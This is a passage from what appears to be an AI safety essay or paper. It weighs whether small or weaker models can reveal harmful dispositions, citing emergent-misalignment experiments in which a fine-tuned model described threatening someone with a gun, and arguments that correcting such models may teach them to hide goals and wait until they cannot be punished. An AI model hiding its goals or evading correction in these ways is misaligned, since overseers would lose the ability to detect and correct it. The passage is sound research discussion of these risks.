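A model with a few billion parameters seems able to play a broadly harmful character, which weakens the idea that harmful dispositions can appear only in very large models. It does not show that small models form goals about power or oversight, because the researchers chose data that would make the models misbehave. A model can also continue a sentence violently without predicting the consequences of its actions, which a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense would require. Schreiber and Goldstein's test combined power-seeking and self-preservation with six other categories, such as bias and violence, so a low overall score does not show that a model favours power.

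The misaligned models also did not hide their misalignment. When asked to complete a sentence about someone who had betrayed its trust, the insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 described confronting the person with a gun. A model with 671 billion parameters can therefore show a harmful disposition openly, which counts against a strong reading of the third premise. But its training gave it no incentive to hide this disposition, and the experiment would have counted a model that had learned to do so as unaffected.

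The code results show another way that tests on a weaker model can miss a problem in a stronger one. A developer who fine-tuned only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code would have seen almost no effect, and might have expected none in a much larger model. The smaller model might have lacked a concept, or the training might have been too weak to bring out a concept it already represented. The medical results make the second explanation more likely, because the same kinds of model became misaligned when the training data was closer to the behaviour tested.

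### What a warning would be worth

Even if a weaker model revealed a dangerous goal, developers' attempts to correct the model might hide the goal without removing it. Cotra expects that punishing each failure would greatly reduce the bad behaviour developers can detect, but would also favour models that wait until nobody can punish them. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that an update after a failure might leave the goal unchanged and improve the model's planning, so that it stops making mistakes that people notice. Developers might then see the goal in the first model that has it but not in that model's successors.

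Carlsmith is more hopeful about training before a model has situational awareness. At that stage, a model with the wrong goal will act on it whenever it gets the chance, so developers can create many such chances and train the goal away. This could still fail if they do not think of the right situations, or do not know when the model becomes aware. Carlsmith thinks catching a model acting on a wrong goal would also be valuable because researchers could study what produced the behaviour and use the example to warn others. They would need to keep a copy of the model from before they corrected it.
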